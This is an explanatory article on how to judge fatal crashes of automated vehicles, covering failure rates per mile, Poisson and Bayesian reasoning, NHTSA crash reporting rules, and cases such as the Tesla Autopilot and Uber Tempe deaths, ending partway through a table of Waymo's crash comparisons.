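# Fatal crashes of automated vehicles: chance, failure rates and design defects

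## The question a fatal crash raises, and who answers it

Automated vehicles are cars and lorries in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. They range from private cars with motorway assistance to taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. US authorities have investigated deaths in crashes of these vehicles since 2016. People tend to argue about each death. Some point out that human drivers kill other people every day, that no system anyone can build will prevent every death, and that a death was bound to happen eventually. Others reply that a design fault caused this death and will cause more when the same circumstances recur.

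The claims that a death was bound to come and that it came from a design fault can both be true, although people usually argue them as rivals. The first is about a whole fleet and rests on its failure rate, which here means the number of deaths or fatal crashes per mile driven across every vehicle running the software. Multiplying that rate by the miles driven gives the number of deaths to expect. On US roads about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles of driving, so a fleet that matched that rate would have about 12 expected deaths in a billion miles, and a fleet twice as safe would have six. Whether a design fault caused a particular death depends on what the sensors registered, what the software did next, and whether a better design would have avoided the collision. Even in the safer fleet, some of the six deaths may trace back to something an engineer could have fixed.

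The same question arose with airbags. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the driverless taxi company Waymo cite an estimate that airbag deployments had killed 320 people by the start of 2009. They also cite an estimate from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives in the US between 1975 and 2017. Manufacturers still redesigned airbags to protect people sitting out of position and to stop unexpected ruptures. Airbags were worth having despite the ruptures, but the lives they saved didn't justify leaving a rupturing airbag in a car.

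With automated vehicles, too, it is easy to confuse how often crashes happen with why a particular crash happened. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) estimated that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The estimate is based on 64 driverless crashes, but it doesn't explain why any of them happened. An engineer who finds a fault behind one of the 64 has not shown that the fleet is more dangerous than human drivers.

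The two claims are related in one respect, because a recurring fault adds to the failure rate. How much it adds depends on how often its trigger occurs and how often the result is fatal. A fault that needs a very rare combination of circumstances may barely change the rate. But every vehicle with the same software has the fault, so if the fleet drives ten times as far, the fault can be expected to kill ten times as many people while the rate stays the same.

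### What the human was supposed to be doing

What a crash shows depends heavily on whether a human was meant to be watching the road. US regulators classify driving automation on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 1, a system helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, it controls both, but the driver must remain "fully and continuously engaged in the driving task", in the words of NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Systems at both levels are driver assistance systems. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2.

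Automated driving systems begin at Level 3, where the software does all the driving in some conditions while a person stays ready to take over on request. At Level 4, which includes Waymo's taxis, nobody needs to be ready to take over as long as the vehicle stays within its set conditions. A Level 5 vehicle would drive itself everywhere, but none exists yet.

Test vehicles are hard to place on this scale. NHTSA counts a prototype as an automated driving system if its makers intend it to become one, even when a safety operator sits at the wheel to watch and intervene. That classification is sensible for regulation, but as evidence, a test vehicle's crash is more like a crash under driver assistance, because safety at the time depended partly on a person staying alert.

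A driverless taxi has no driver whose inattention could explain a crash, so investigators must look for the cause in the system, the company that runs it, the road and the other people on it. The operator of a test vehicle can usually intervene before a software failure causes a crash, so the vehicle's crash record makes the software look safer than it is. A company could test for years with few collisions and still have software that is unfit to drive alone.

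When a driver assistance system is in use, the crash rate depends on both the driver and the software. A good rate is therefore no evidence that the software could manage by itself, and drivers may be largely responsible for a bad one. IIHS notes that the monotony of supervising wears down attention and that many drivers trust these systems too much. If a system makes it easy to stop watching, the driver's inattention is partly a product of the design. NHTSA says in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about its crash reporting rules, that it uses crash data to judge whether makers are designing adequately for foreseeable misuse.

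### Cause, root cause, fault, liability and defect

Suppose a car under driver assistance drives into the side of a lorry crossing its path, and the car's driver dies. People will soon use five words to discuss the crash, often as if they meant the same thing.

The crash has several causes. The software did not brake, the driver was looking down, and the lorry pulled out. If any one of these had been different, the driver might have lived. A root cause comes earlier, in design, process or organisation. For example, the company may never have tested its software against crossing lorries, or may have chosen to let drivers use the feature on roads with cross traffic.

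Legal fault is conduct that fell short of what the law expects of a person or company. Engineers also use "fault" for something wrong with a product, so "design fault" is the clearer term for that. Liability is the legal duty to answer for the harm, normally by paying. It often follows fault, but in much of the US a maker can be liable for a defective product even if nobody was careless.

A defect is a property of a product, so a whole class of vehicles can share it. In US vehicle law, a safety-related defect is one that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and the maker must recall the affected vehicles. If the software in the example cannot recognise a crossing lorry, every car that runs it has the same defect, including cars that have never encountered a crossing lorry. Whether the driver who died was also careless is a separate question. NHTSA can open a defect investigation based on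 incidents that did not involve a crash.

### Who decides what

No single US body rules on all five. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates selected crashes and determines their "probable cause", but does not assign blame. Its regulations describe investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties", and a federal statute bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. The NTSB can recommend changes to companies, states and other agencies, but it cannot order a recall.

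"Probable cause" also has a narrower meaning than the term suggests. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), on a death in Tempe, Arizona, gives the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone, and lists the testing company's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Anyone who reads "probable cause" as "root cause" will wrongly conclude that the NTSB cleared the company.

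NHTSA has the powers that the NTSB lacks. It can demand information, investigate possible defects and require recalls. Its authority covers both automated driving systems and driver assistance systems, which the law treats as motor vehicle equipment. Manufacturers must report safety-related defects to NHTSA, even if the agency has not noticed them. NHTSA does not decide who was to blame for a particular death or who should compensate the family.

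Police establish whether anyone broke traffic or criminal law, and prosecutors choose whether to charge someone, knowing that they must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Civil courts decide liability and damages between the parties in front of them, usually by asking whether a claim is more likely true than not. So a prosecutor can charge a driver while NHTSA investigates the car, without contradiction, and a decision not to prosecute is very weak evidence that a system was sound.

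### The Standing General Order

NHTSA learns of many crashes through its Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021. The order applies only to the companies NHTSA names in it, of which there were 106 in May 2026, and not to private owners. Companies that report late or untruthfully risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if anyone died or went to hospital, an air bag went off in any of the vehicles, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other "vulnerable road user". For automated driving systems, crashes after which any vehicle needs towing also count. A death counts whether or not the person was inside the automated vehicle.

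Less serious crashes must be reported only if they involve an automated driving system, and the reports are due by the fifteenth of the following month. A crash qualifies if property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. It also qualifies with less damage if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. This excludes many minor crashes in which someone else drove into a stationary robotaxi.

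Two of the definitions are deliberately wide. The order applies if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash, which allows for handovers and for drivers who are confused about which mode the car is in. A company has "notice" of a crash once it has heard an allegation, including from a newspaper or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. An entry in the database therefore establishes that a company learned of a crash, or an alleged crash, that met the criteria, but not that the automation was in control at impact or caused the crash. The database can also miss crashes in private cars, because makers cannot report crashes they never hear about.

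The current reporting rules took effect on 16 June 2025. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline for certain reports, introduced the $1,000 threshold, and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash or to file monthly reports when they had nothing to report. IIHS points out that under the old rules, a vehicle that scraped its underside turning into a car park had a reportable crash. A fall in the number of reports after June 2025 may therefore be partly due to the new rules. Deaths must still be reported, so the change should affect counts of fatal crashes much less.

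The order does not collect mileage. In 2026 NHTSA declined to add it, describing the order as "an early-warning mechanism" for defects that is not currently designed to support like-for-like comparisons between technologies. This is defensible for an agency looking for defects, since a run of similar crashes deserves investigation whatever the mileage. But nobody can compute a failure rate without miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. NHTSA kept the order in its current form and plans to make it a permanent regulation.

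### The US death rate and its units

A fleet's failure rate means little without a benchmark, the human crash rate. The usual starting point is the national traffic death rate. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports 39,254 deaths over 3,294 billion vehicle miles, or 1.19 per 100 million miles. Some work written before that count came out, including the paper by Scanlon and colleagues, gives 39,345 deaths and 1.20 per 100 million miles. That earlier death toll was a projection from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities in 2024* (2025).

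NHTSA counts anyone, inside or outside a vehicle, who dies within 30 days of a crash on a public road. The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, counts deaths up to a year after the crash and includes crashes off public roads, so its total for the same year is 42,789.

The rate also varies by year, and even more by state. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles for 2021 and a provisional 1.10 for 2025. In 2024 the rate was 0.59 in Massachusetts and 1.82 in Mississippi. A fleet confined to a few cities could beat the national average just by driving where the death rate is lower.

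The rate also depends on the unit counted, which is easier to overlook. One crash can involve several vehicles and kill several people, so deaths, fatal crashes and vehicles in fatal crashes give three different rates for the same year on the same roads. The National Safety Council estimated the vehicle count below, and the other two counts come from NHTSA.

| Unit (US, 2024) | Number | Per 100 million vehicle miles | Vehicle miles per event |
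|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 39,254 | 1.19 | 84 million |
| Fatal crashes | 36,297 | 1.10 | 91 million |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes | 55,620 | 1.69 | 59 million |

When a company counts its fatal crashes, it normally counts vehicles, adding one each time one of its cars is in a fatal crash, regardless of who else was involved. The matching human figure is in the bottom row. If a fleet exactly as dangerous as ordinary US traffic drove a billion miles, its vehicles would be in about 17 fatal crashes. Comparing that with the middle row, which gives 11, would make the fleet look about 50% worse than human drivers, even though it is equally dangerous. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for a company that benefits from the correction, call such comparisons "mathematically-invalid", and their arithmetic is correct.

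## What a small number of deaths can and cannot show

If the units match, we can compare a fleet's deaths per mile with the human rate. But when the fleet has had only zero, one or two deaths, luck can change its rate a great deal. A fleet with one death could easily have had none, or three, with the same software over the same miles. The usual way to work out how much luck matters is the Poisson model, which gives the chance of each possible count of rare events.

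The model needs only the expected number of deaths, written μ (the Greek letter mu), which is the failure rate multiplied by the miles. A fleet with a rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles that drives 50 million miles has a μ of 0.6. The chance of exactly k deaths is then

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). For no deaths the formula shrinks to e^(−μ). The fleet in the example has a 55% chance of no deaths, a 33% chance of one and a 12% chance of two or more. It is exactly as dangerous as ordinary US traffic, and it will still probably have a clean record after 50 million miles.

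Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) set out the model's assumptions in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*: the expected count grows in proportion to the miles, one event does not change the chance of another, and two events never happen at once. A crash that kills two people violates the last assumption, so the model fits counts of fatal crashes slightly better than counts of deaths. The other two assumptions are more problematic, but treating them as true for now makes the calculations easier to follow.

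### How many miles without a death

A fleet that has had no deaths could still have a true death rate above zero. Statisticians usually rule out any rate at which the chance of seeing no deaths would be less than 5%. If the expected number of deaths is μ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−μ), which equals 0.05 when μ is 2.996. This gives the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit on the rate at about three divided by the distance driven without a death.

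In *Driving to safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to automated vehicles. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the fleet must drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo says its driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026.

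The 95% means that a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 95% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. It is not the probability that a fleet with no deaths over that distance is safer than human drivers. Calculating that probability also requires some estimate, made without using the fleet's record, of how safe the fleet was likely to be.

One death sharply raises the number of miles a fleet must drive before a count of one or fewer would have only a 5% chance at the human rate. That chance is e^(−μ) × (1 + μ), where μ is the expected number of deaths, and it falls to 0.05 when μ is 4.74. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet reaches that μ after 435 million miles. The same calculation gives the other rows.

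| Deaths so far | Expected deaths needed at the human rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

A company has to choose its row in advance. If it plans for 275 million miles but extends the test to 435 million when someone dies, a fleet with exactly the human death rate gets two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

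All these distances are enough only if the fleet is much safer than human drivers. One death in 435 million miles is about a fifth of the human rate. Showing a modest improvement takes far longer, because the gap in expected deaths has to be clearly larger than the random scatter, which is roughly the square root of the expected count. Kalra and Paddock considered a fleet with a true rate 20% below the human one, or 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. After 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 expected deaths and the fleet about 43. The gap is 11 and the typical scatter around 43 is between six and seven, so the difference is only just significant at the 95% level.

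Even then, the fleet has only about a 50% chance of passing, since its actual number of deaths is as likely to be above 43 as below. For an 80% chance, Kalra and Paddock calculated that the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 518 years. If the true improvement is 5%, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. Just measuring a human-level death rate to within 20% requires about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

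Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to show that automated vehicles have them no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock put the distance at 3.9 million miles without a reported injury and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash.

### One death in 130 million miles

In 2016 the driver of a Tesla Model S died near Williston, Florida, while using Autopilot, a driver assistance system. In a statement on 30 June, which WRAL TechWire reprinted, Tesla said this was the first known death in just over 130 million Autopilot miles, compared with one death every 94 million miles for all US vehicles. Tesla claimed a "statistically significant improvement in safety" over manual driving when drivers supervised the system.

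One death in 130 million miles is a rate of 0.77 per 100 million, compared with the US figure of 1.06, but one death is too few to show that Autopilot with a supervising driver was safer than ordinary traffic. The lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of one or more deaths, and the upper end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of one or fewer. For a count of one, these rates correspond to 0.025 and 5.57 expected deaths. Dividing by 130 million miles gives an interval from 0.02 to 4.3 deaths per 100 million. The true rate could have been anywhere from about a fiftieth of the US figure to four times it.

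If Autopilot made no difference, the expected number of deaths in 130 million miles, at one per 94 million miles, would be 1.38, and the chance of one or none would be 60%. If Autopilot had doubled the death rate, the chance would still have been 24%. Statistical significance requires the first of these chances to be below 5%, so a single death over this distance could not support Tesla's claim, whatever other data the company held.

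Within hours, a commentator quoted in CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016) said the figures were "not enough data to allow a meaningful statement". FreightWaves' *It's happened*, a report on the Uber death of March 2018, still compared the 130 million miles with the 2016 US figure of one death per 84.7 million miles and concluded that autonomous vehicles were "by and large, already safer" than human-driven ones. It also called the Florida death driverless, but the car had a driver whose job was to watch the road, so the figure was not evidence about driverless vehicles.

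### One death in 3 million miles

In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety operator aboard killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Streetsblog's *Car Companies Failed at Regulating Themselves* (2018) reports that Uber's cars had driven about 3 million miles by then, and that human drivers had one death per 86 million miles. At first sight, these figures suggest that Uber's cars were nearly thirty times as dangerous as human drivers.

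At a human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect 0.036 deaths in 3 million miles. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.036), or 3.5%. Many people would call one death in that distance significantly worse than human driving because 3.5% is below the customary 5% threshold, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 186 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes the human rate.

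The two results come from different tests. The usual interval is two-sided: it allows for a fleet that is worse than expected or better, and puts 2.5% at each end. A chance of 3.5% is not small enough to fall outside it. A one-sided test looks only for a fleet that is worse and spends the whole 5% on that side. There is also a choice between exact methods. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, used the "mid-P" version, which counts only half the probability of the result actually observed. Its purpose is to offset the excessive caution of exact intervals when counts are small. Applied to Uber's 3 million miles, the methods give these lower limits:

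| Method, at 95% | Lowest rate not ruled out, per 100 million miles | Human rate of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, two-sided | 0.84 | Not ruled out |
| Exact, one-sided | 1.7 | Ruled out |
| Mid-P, two-sided | 1.7 | Ruled out |

All three methods are legitimate. A regulator who had decided before the crash to look only for fleets worse than human drivers could properly use the one-sided test, but choosing it after the death, because the death suggests the fleet is worse, makes it easier for the fleet to fail. The evidence is the same in every row, so whether 3.5% falls above or below a threshold is a weak basis for either condemning the cars or clearing them.

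Uber's mileage is also uncertain. An earlier Streetsblog report (2018), citing Forbes, says Uber passed 2 million miles in September 2017 and was adding another million every 100 days. That would put the total nearer 4 million by the time of the crash and raise the chance of a death from 3.5% to 4.7%. The result also depends on the unit, because Uber's count is of its own vehicles in fatal crashes rather than of deaths. The matching US figure for 2024 is 1.69 vehicles per 100 million miles. With that benchmark, the chance is 4.9% over 3 million miles and 6.5% over 4 million. At 6.5%, even the one-sided test no longer rules out the human rate.

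Specialists made mistakes with the same case. In a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, noted that driverless cars had covered about 485,000 test miles in California in 2017, and doubted that one death could support any reliable rate. Smith's next message quotes a reply from Peter Bishop, the chief scientist of a safety consultancy, that the data ruled out human-level safety for Uber with 99.998% confidence. That figure matches a calculation based on two or more deaths in 485,000 miles, but there was only one death, and Uber's own cars had driven 3 million miles. Calculating for one or more deaths lowers the confidence to 99.4%, and also using Uber's mileage lowers it to 96.5%, which is a borderline result.

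### Adding what people knew beforehand

The 3.5% is the chance of a death if Uber's cars were as safe as human drivers. It's easy to misread as the chance that the cars were that safe, given that a death occurred. Calculating that chance requires Bayes' rule, which combines the new evidence with a prior, the probability someone gave each possibility before seeing the evidence.

If Uber's test operation, including its operators, matched the human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of exactly one death in 3 million miles was 3.5%. If it was twenty times as dangerous, at 24 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance was 35%. The death therefore multiplies the odds of the higher rate against the human rate by ten, whatever those odds were before.

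Someone who trusted the trained operators might have given the possibility that the cars were dangerous a prior probability of 10%, or odds of one to nine. The death raises it to 53%. Someone more doubtful might have started at 50% and would now be at 91%. There were grounds for doubt. Morris (2018) reported in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that Uber's cars had failed more often and more dramatically than competitors' for over a year. The two people give the death the same weight as evidence but still disagree about how likely it is that the cars were dangerous.

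The result also depends on the rates one compares. If the alternative is five times the human rate instead of twenty, the death multiplies the odds by 4.3, and the trusting observer's probability rises only to 32%. No alternative rate can produce a factor above 10.6. One death in so few miles should make observers think the cars are more likely to be dangerous, but it can't outweigh good earlier evidence that they were safe.

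Treating every rate as equally likely doesn't avoid the argument about priors, because it favors high rates. Before anyone has driven a mile, it makes a rate between 100 and 200 deaths per 100 million miles a hundred times as likely as one between 1 and 2. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a formula of this kind, in which the result follows a gamma distribution, a standard curve for uncertain rates. For Uber, an equal weight on every rate gives a 95% range of 8 to 186 deaths per 100 million miles and a 0.06% probability that the cars were as safe as human drivers.

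Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, propose a more cautious approach. An assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. To show human-level safety, a company needs 69 million miles without a death if the initial confidence is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%. Kalra and Paddock's figure is 275 million.

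Zhao and colleagues also consider a company that has its first death, finds no design fault, puts the death down to "bad luck" and asks to go on testing. If the company had just completed the 69 million miles, it would need to drive roughly 1.5 billion more without another death, under their formula, before it could make the same claim again. The number is so large because the company had shortened its testing by relying on a strong prior belief that its cars almost never kill. An early death is strong evidence against that belief, so the company cannot reasonably treat it as a minor setback.

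### Starting the count because someone died

Another weakness of all these calculations is that people did them because there had been a death, and nobody publishes a significance test when a fleet passes 3 million miles without a fatal crash.

Suppose twenty companies each drive 3 million test miles at exactly the human death rate. Each has a 3.5% chance of a death, but the chance of at least one death among the twenty is 51%. If there is a death, reporters will work out the 3.5% for that company and ignore the other nineteen. The figure would be correct if they had picked the company in advance, but it is misleading because they picked it for its crash.

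Stopping the count at a fleet's first death causes a similar bias. Dividing one death by the miles driven up to that point gives a rate higher than the true one 63% of the time, because the first death usually comes before the fleet has driven the average distance between deaths. Counting up to a date fixed beforehand avoids this bias, as does including comparable fleets that have had no deaths. Using Bayes' rule does not prevent bias if the analyst chooses the prior after reading about the crash.

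### A fleet's rate is a sum over situations

The failure rate, treated so far as a single number, combines the risks of the many different situations a car meets. It is the sum, over all these situations, of how often each one arises multiplied by the chance of a death when it does. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines failure probability in this way. The mix of situations a system meets in real use is called its "operational profile".

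The invented fleet below has half the death rate of human drivers. Its one repeatable fault is that it often fails to brake for a lorry crossing its path.

| Situation | Times met per 100 million miles | Fleet's chance of a death each time | Fleet's deaths per 100 million miles | Human drivers' deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry crossing the road ahead | 300 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
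| Pedestrian stepping into the road | 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Turn across oncoming traffic | 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Everything else | 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Total | | | 0.60 | 1.20 |

This fleet has six expected deaths over a billion miles, compared with twelve for human drivers. If exactly six occur, the fleet passes a one-sided test at the 5% level, and its maker can fairly say that it is safer than human drivers. Three of the six deaths come from the crossing lorries, where the fleet is thirty times as dangerous as a human driver. If engineers bring its performance there up to the human level, the fleet's rate falls from 0.60 to 0.31 deaths per 100 million miles, which prevents about three deaths per billion miles.

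The total alone cannot show the fault, because a fleet with 0.15 deaths in each of the four rows would have the same total but no single fault worth a recall.

Deaths are more informative when sorted by situation. Human drivers would be expected to have 0.1 deaths from crossing lorries in a billion miles, and the chance of three or more is about 1 in 6,500. That calculation is fair only if someone defined the category before seeing the crashes, because almost any three deaths have something in common when there are enough details to choose from.

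How much real fleets differ from human drivers also depends on the situation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of Waymo's driverless cars in which the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The paper's own comparison covers the mix of crash types across companies and uses no mileage, so it cannot give crash rates. If the rate of one crash type falls by less than the total rate, that type will make up a larger share of crashes even though it has become rarer.

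Some faults are so rare that testing is unlikely to find them. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM systems, in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults may barely improve safety, while one common fault can cause most of the failures. But in a fleet of 5,000 cars driving around the clock, even one of these rare faults would cause a failure about once a year.

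### Where the assumptions give way

The Poisson model can still hold for cars that run the same software. If the cars share a fault in handling crossing lorries but meet those lorries independently of one another, the fault only raises the crash rate. But nobody knows beforehand whether a new release contains a bad fault, and if one car has it, so does every other car running that release.

Suppose that nine software releases in ten have a rate of 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles and the tenth has a rate of 7.5. The average is 1.2, the same as for human drivers. Over 100 million miles with a single release, the chance of no deaths is 55%, compared with 30% for a fleet with a steady rate of 1.2. The chance of five or more deaths is 8.7%, compared with 0.8%. Shared faults make both zero deaths and many deaths more likely at the same average rate, so confidence intervals that assume a steady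 rate are too narrow. A fault in a map or a remote service could also affect many cars on the same day, and then one crash would make another more likely.

The remedy in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* is to identify common causes in the design, split the data by cause and estimate each rate separately. This requires records of how each failure happened. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that decides whether a car must intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. They found that an assessor who knows only the total number of failures can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to use the data conservatively.

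Companies usually change their software during testing, so Uber's 3 million miles probably came from many versions. Using all of those miles to estimate a failure rate assumes that the old versions resemble the new one, but the miles since the last release provide too little data on their own. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each release as a sudden change in the risk that an insurer covers. As a compromise, Jang's model estimates the risk for each city or version partly from data on the others, with a weight that depends on the data.

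The more confident one is that a software update did no harm, the more the miles driven before it count as evidence that the new version is safe. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues consider a version that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough in their earlier example to show human-level safety. If the next version is certain to be no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% confidence, it needs 19 million more, and at 80%, about 170 million. The same calculation applies when a company moves unchanged software to a new city.

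**Easier or harder miles.** A test fleet may drive in easier or harder conditions than those behind the human death rate. According to Driverless Future, a website on automated vehicles, interstate highways accounted for about a quarter of US miles driven in 2015 but only about 12% of fatal crashes, so miles on them were about half as deadly as average. If drivers used Autopilot only on such roads, the expected number of deaths at the human rate over Tesla's 130 million miles would be about 0.7 instead of 1.38, and one death would be slightly more than expected.

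The bias can go the other way. Fortune (2017) noted that Uber drove many of its test miles in urban Pittsburgh, arguably a harder setting than a California highway. Smith wondered whether Arizona's good weather made test results there look better than they would in a Michigan winter. Uber's cars also had operators who could intervene, so the record over 3 million miles reflects the combined performance of car and operator.

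The human benchmark also changes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the US death rate rose from 1.11 to 1.37 per 100 million miles during the pandemic, even though people drove less. The distance a fleet must cover without a death to show that it is safer than human drivers therefore falls from 270 million miles to 219 million, even if its cars have not improved.

### Objections to Kalra and Paddock

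Driverless Future published the fullest criticism of Kalra and Paddock's work. One complaint is that they should have divided fatal crashes by miles, rather than deaths, since the number of people who die in a crash depends on much besides the driving. This is right, but with 2015 data the change raises the requirement slightly, to 291 million miles, which doesn't help the critic's case. Counting vehicles in fatal crashes, the unit that suits a company's own records, lowers the requirement. On 2024 figures, a fleet would need 177 million miles without a fatal crash, compared with 252 million using the death rate.

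A more important objection is that injuries and minor crashes are also evidence. Kalra and Paddock themselves calculated that measuring injury and crash rates takes far less driving than measuring death rates. The disagreement is over whether a car much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is also better at avoiding fatal ones. Driverless Future argues that this is very likely, and finds it hard to imagine a system for which it wouldn't be true, so a few million miles can already show a good deal about a car's safety.

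The invented fleet above meets a crossing lorry 300 times in 100 million miles. Even if one encounter in a hundred ended in a crash, that would add only three crashes, compared with about 190 reported for human drivers over the same distance, but those three would account for half the fleet's deaths. Injury and crash counts are useful early evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare faults that are usually fatal.

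Driverless Future also objects to assuming a constant failure rate. When a fault appears in one car, the company can repair every car by software, and it can take the whole fleet off the road at once if the fault is serious enough. Each failure should therefore tend to lower the rate. This is an advantage over most products, but it depends on the company finding the cause and on the repair not introducing a new fault. The repaired version will also have been driven few miles. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) addresses this issue with a model in which safety changes after vehicles go on sale.

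Young points out that the bell-curve approximation Kalra and Paddock used to get 5 billion miles is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and concludes that a fleet typically needs only millions of miles. But the 5-billion-mile case involves about 43 deaths, which is enough for the approximation to work fairly well. An exact calculation is slightly less favourable to the fleet. If its death rate were the same as that of human drivers, the chance of 43 or fewer deaths over that distance would be about 7%, so 5 billion miles would not quite be enough.

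The estimates differ so widely, from millions to billions of miles, mostly because the researchers asked different questions. Young considers fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes, and Kalra and Paddock's own estimate for a fleet with none was also in the millions. With their benchmark, the mid-P method lowers that estimate from 275 million miles to 211 million.

The last objection is that if regulators keep a safe system off the road while they wait for proof, people die in crashes that it would have prevented. Kalra has made the same argument. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes her work with David Groves on 500 scenarios, which found that introducing the vehicles earlier could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time by letting them improve sooner. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 paper concluded that test driving alone could not show whether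 the vehicles were safe before release. It did not recommend holding them back until they had driven the billions of miles, but called for other methods of testing, pilot schemes, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

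## Crash rates of whole fleets and the reports behind them

A fleet with too few deaths to judge its fatal crash rate can still have enough crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags to compare with human driving. Waymo makes this comparison itself and publishes the data. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, about 92 million of them in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that over this distance its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had.

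### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo identifies its crashes from the reports it files under the Standing General Order and sorts them by outcome. An injury crash is one in which anyone, inside or outside the Waymo, reportedly suffered any injury. An airbag crash is one in which an airbag went off in any vehicle involved. For serious injuries, Waymo requests the police report and counts the crash if an officer recorded someone as killed or incapacitated. It relies on the officer's judgement because the figures for human drivers also come from police records.

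The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. Waymo counts vehicles in crashes for both its own fleet and human drivers, so the units match. It then makes two adjustments that raise the human rate.

The first allows for where the cars drive. Taxis go where their passengers are, which tends to be busy districts with more crashes per mile. Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights each cell's human crash rate by Waymo's own miles there. Waymo (2025) reported in its release notes that, on data through July 2024, this weighting raised the benchmark by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes. The higher benchmark makes Waymo look safer by comparison, but there is a good reason for the adjustment.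 Scanlon and colleagues cite a study of a driverless fleet in San Francisco whose early test area had a lower human crash rate than the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, the human crash rate for the fleet's mix of streets was more than 30% above the county's.

The other adjustment, which Waymo applies only to injury crashes, accounts for crashes that people never report to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so every 68 reported crashes represent 100 actual ones, which raises the benchmark by 47%. This adjustment is easier to dispute because the estimate is national and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary by location. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, although some of those probably go unreported too.

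| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo vehicles per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
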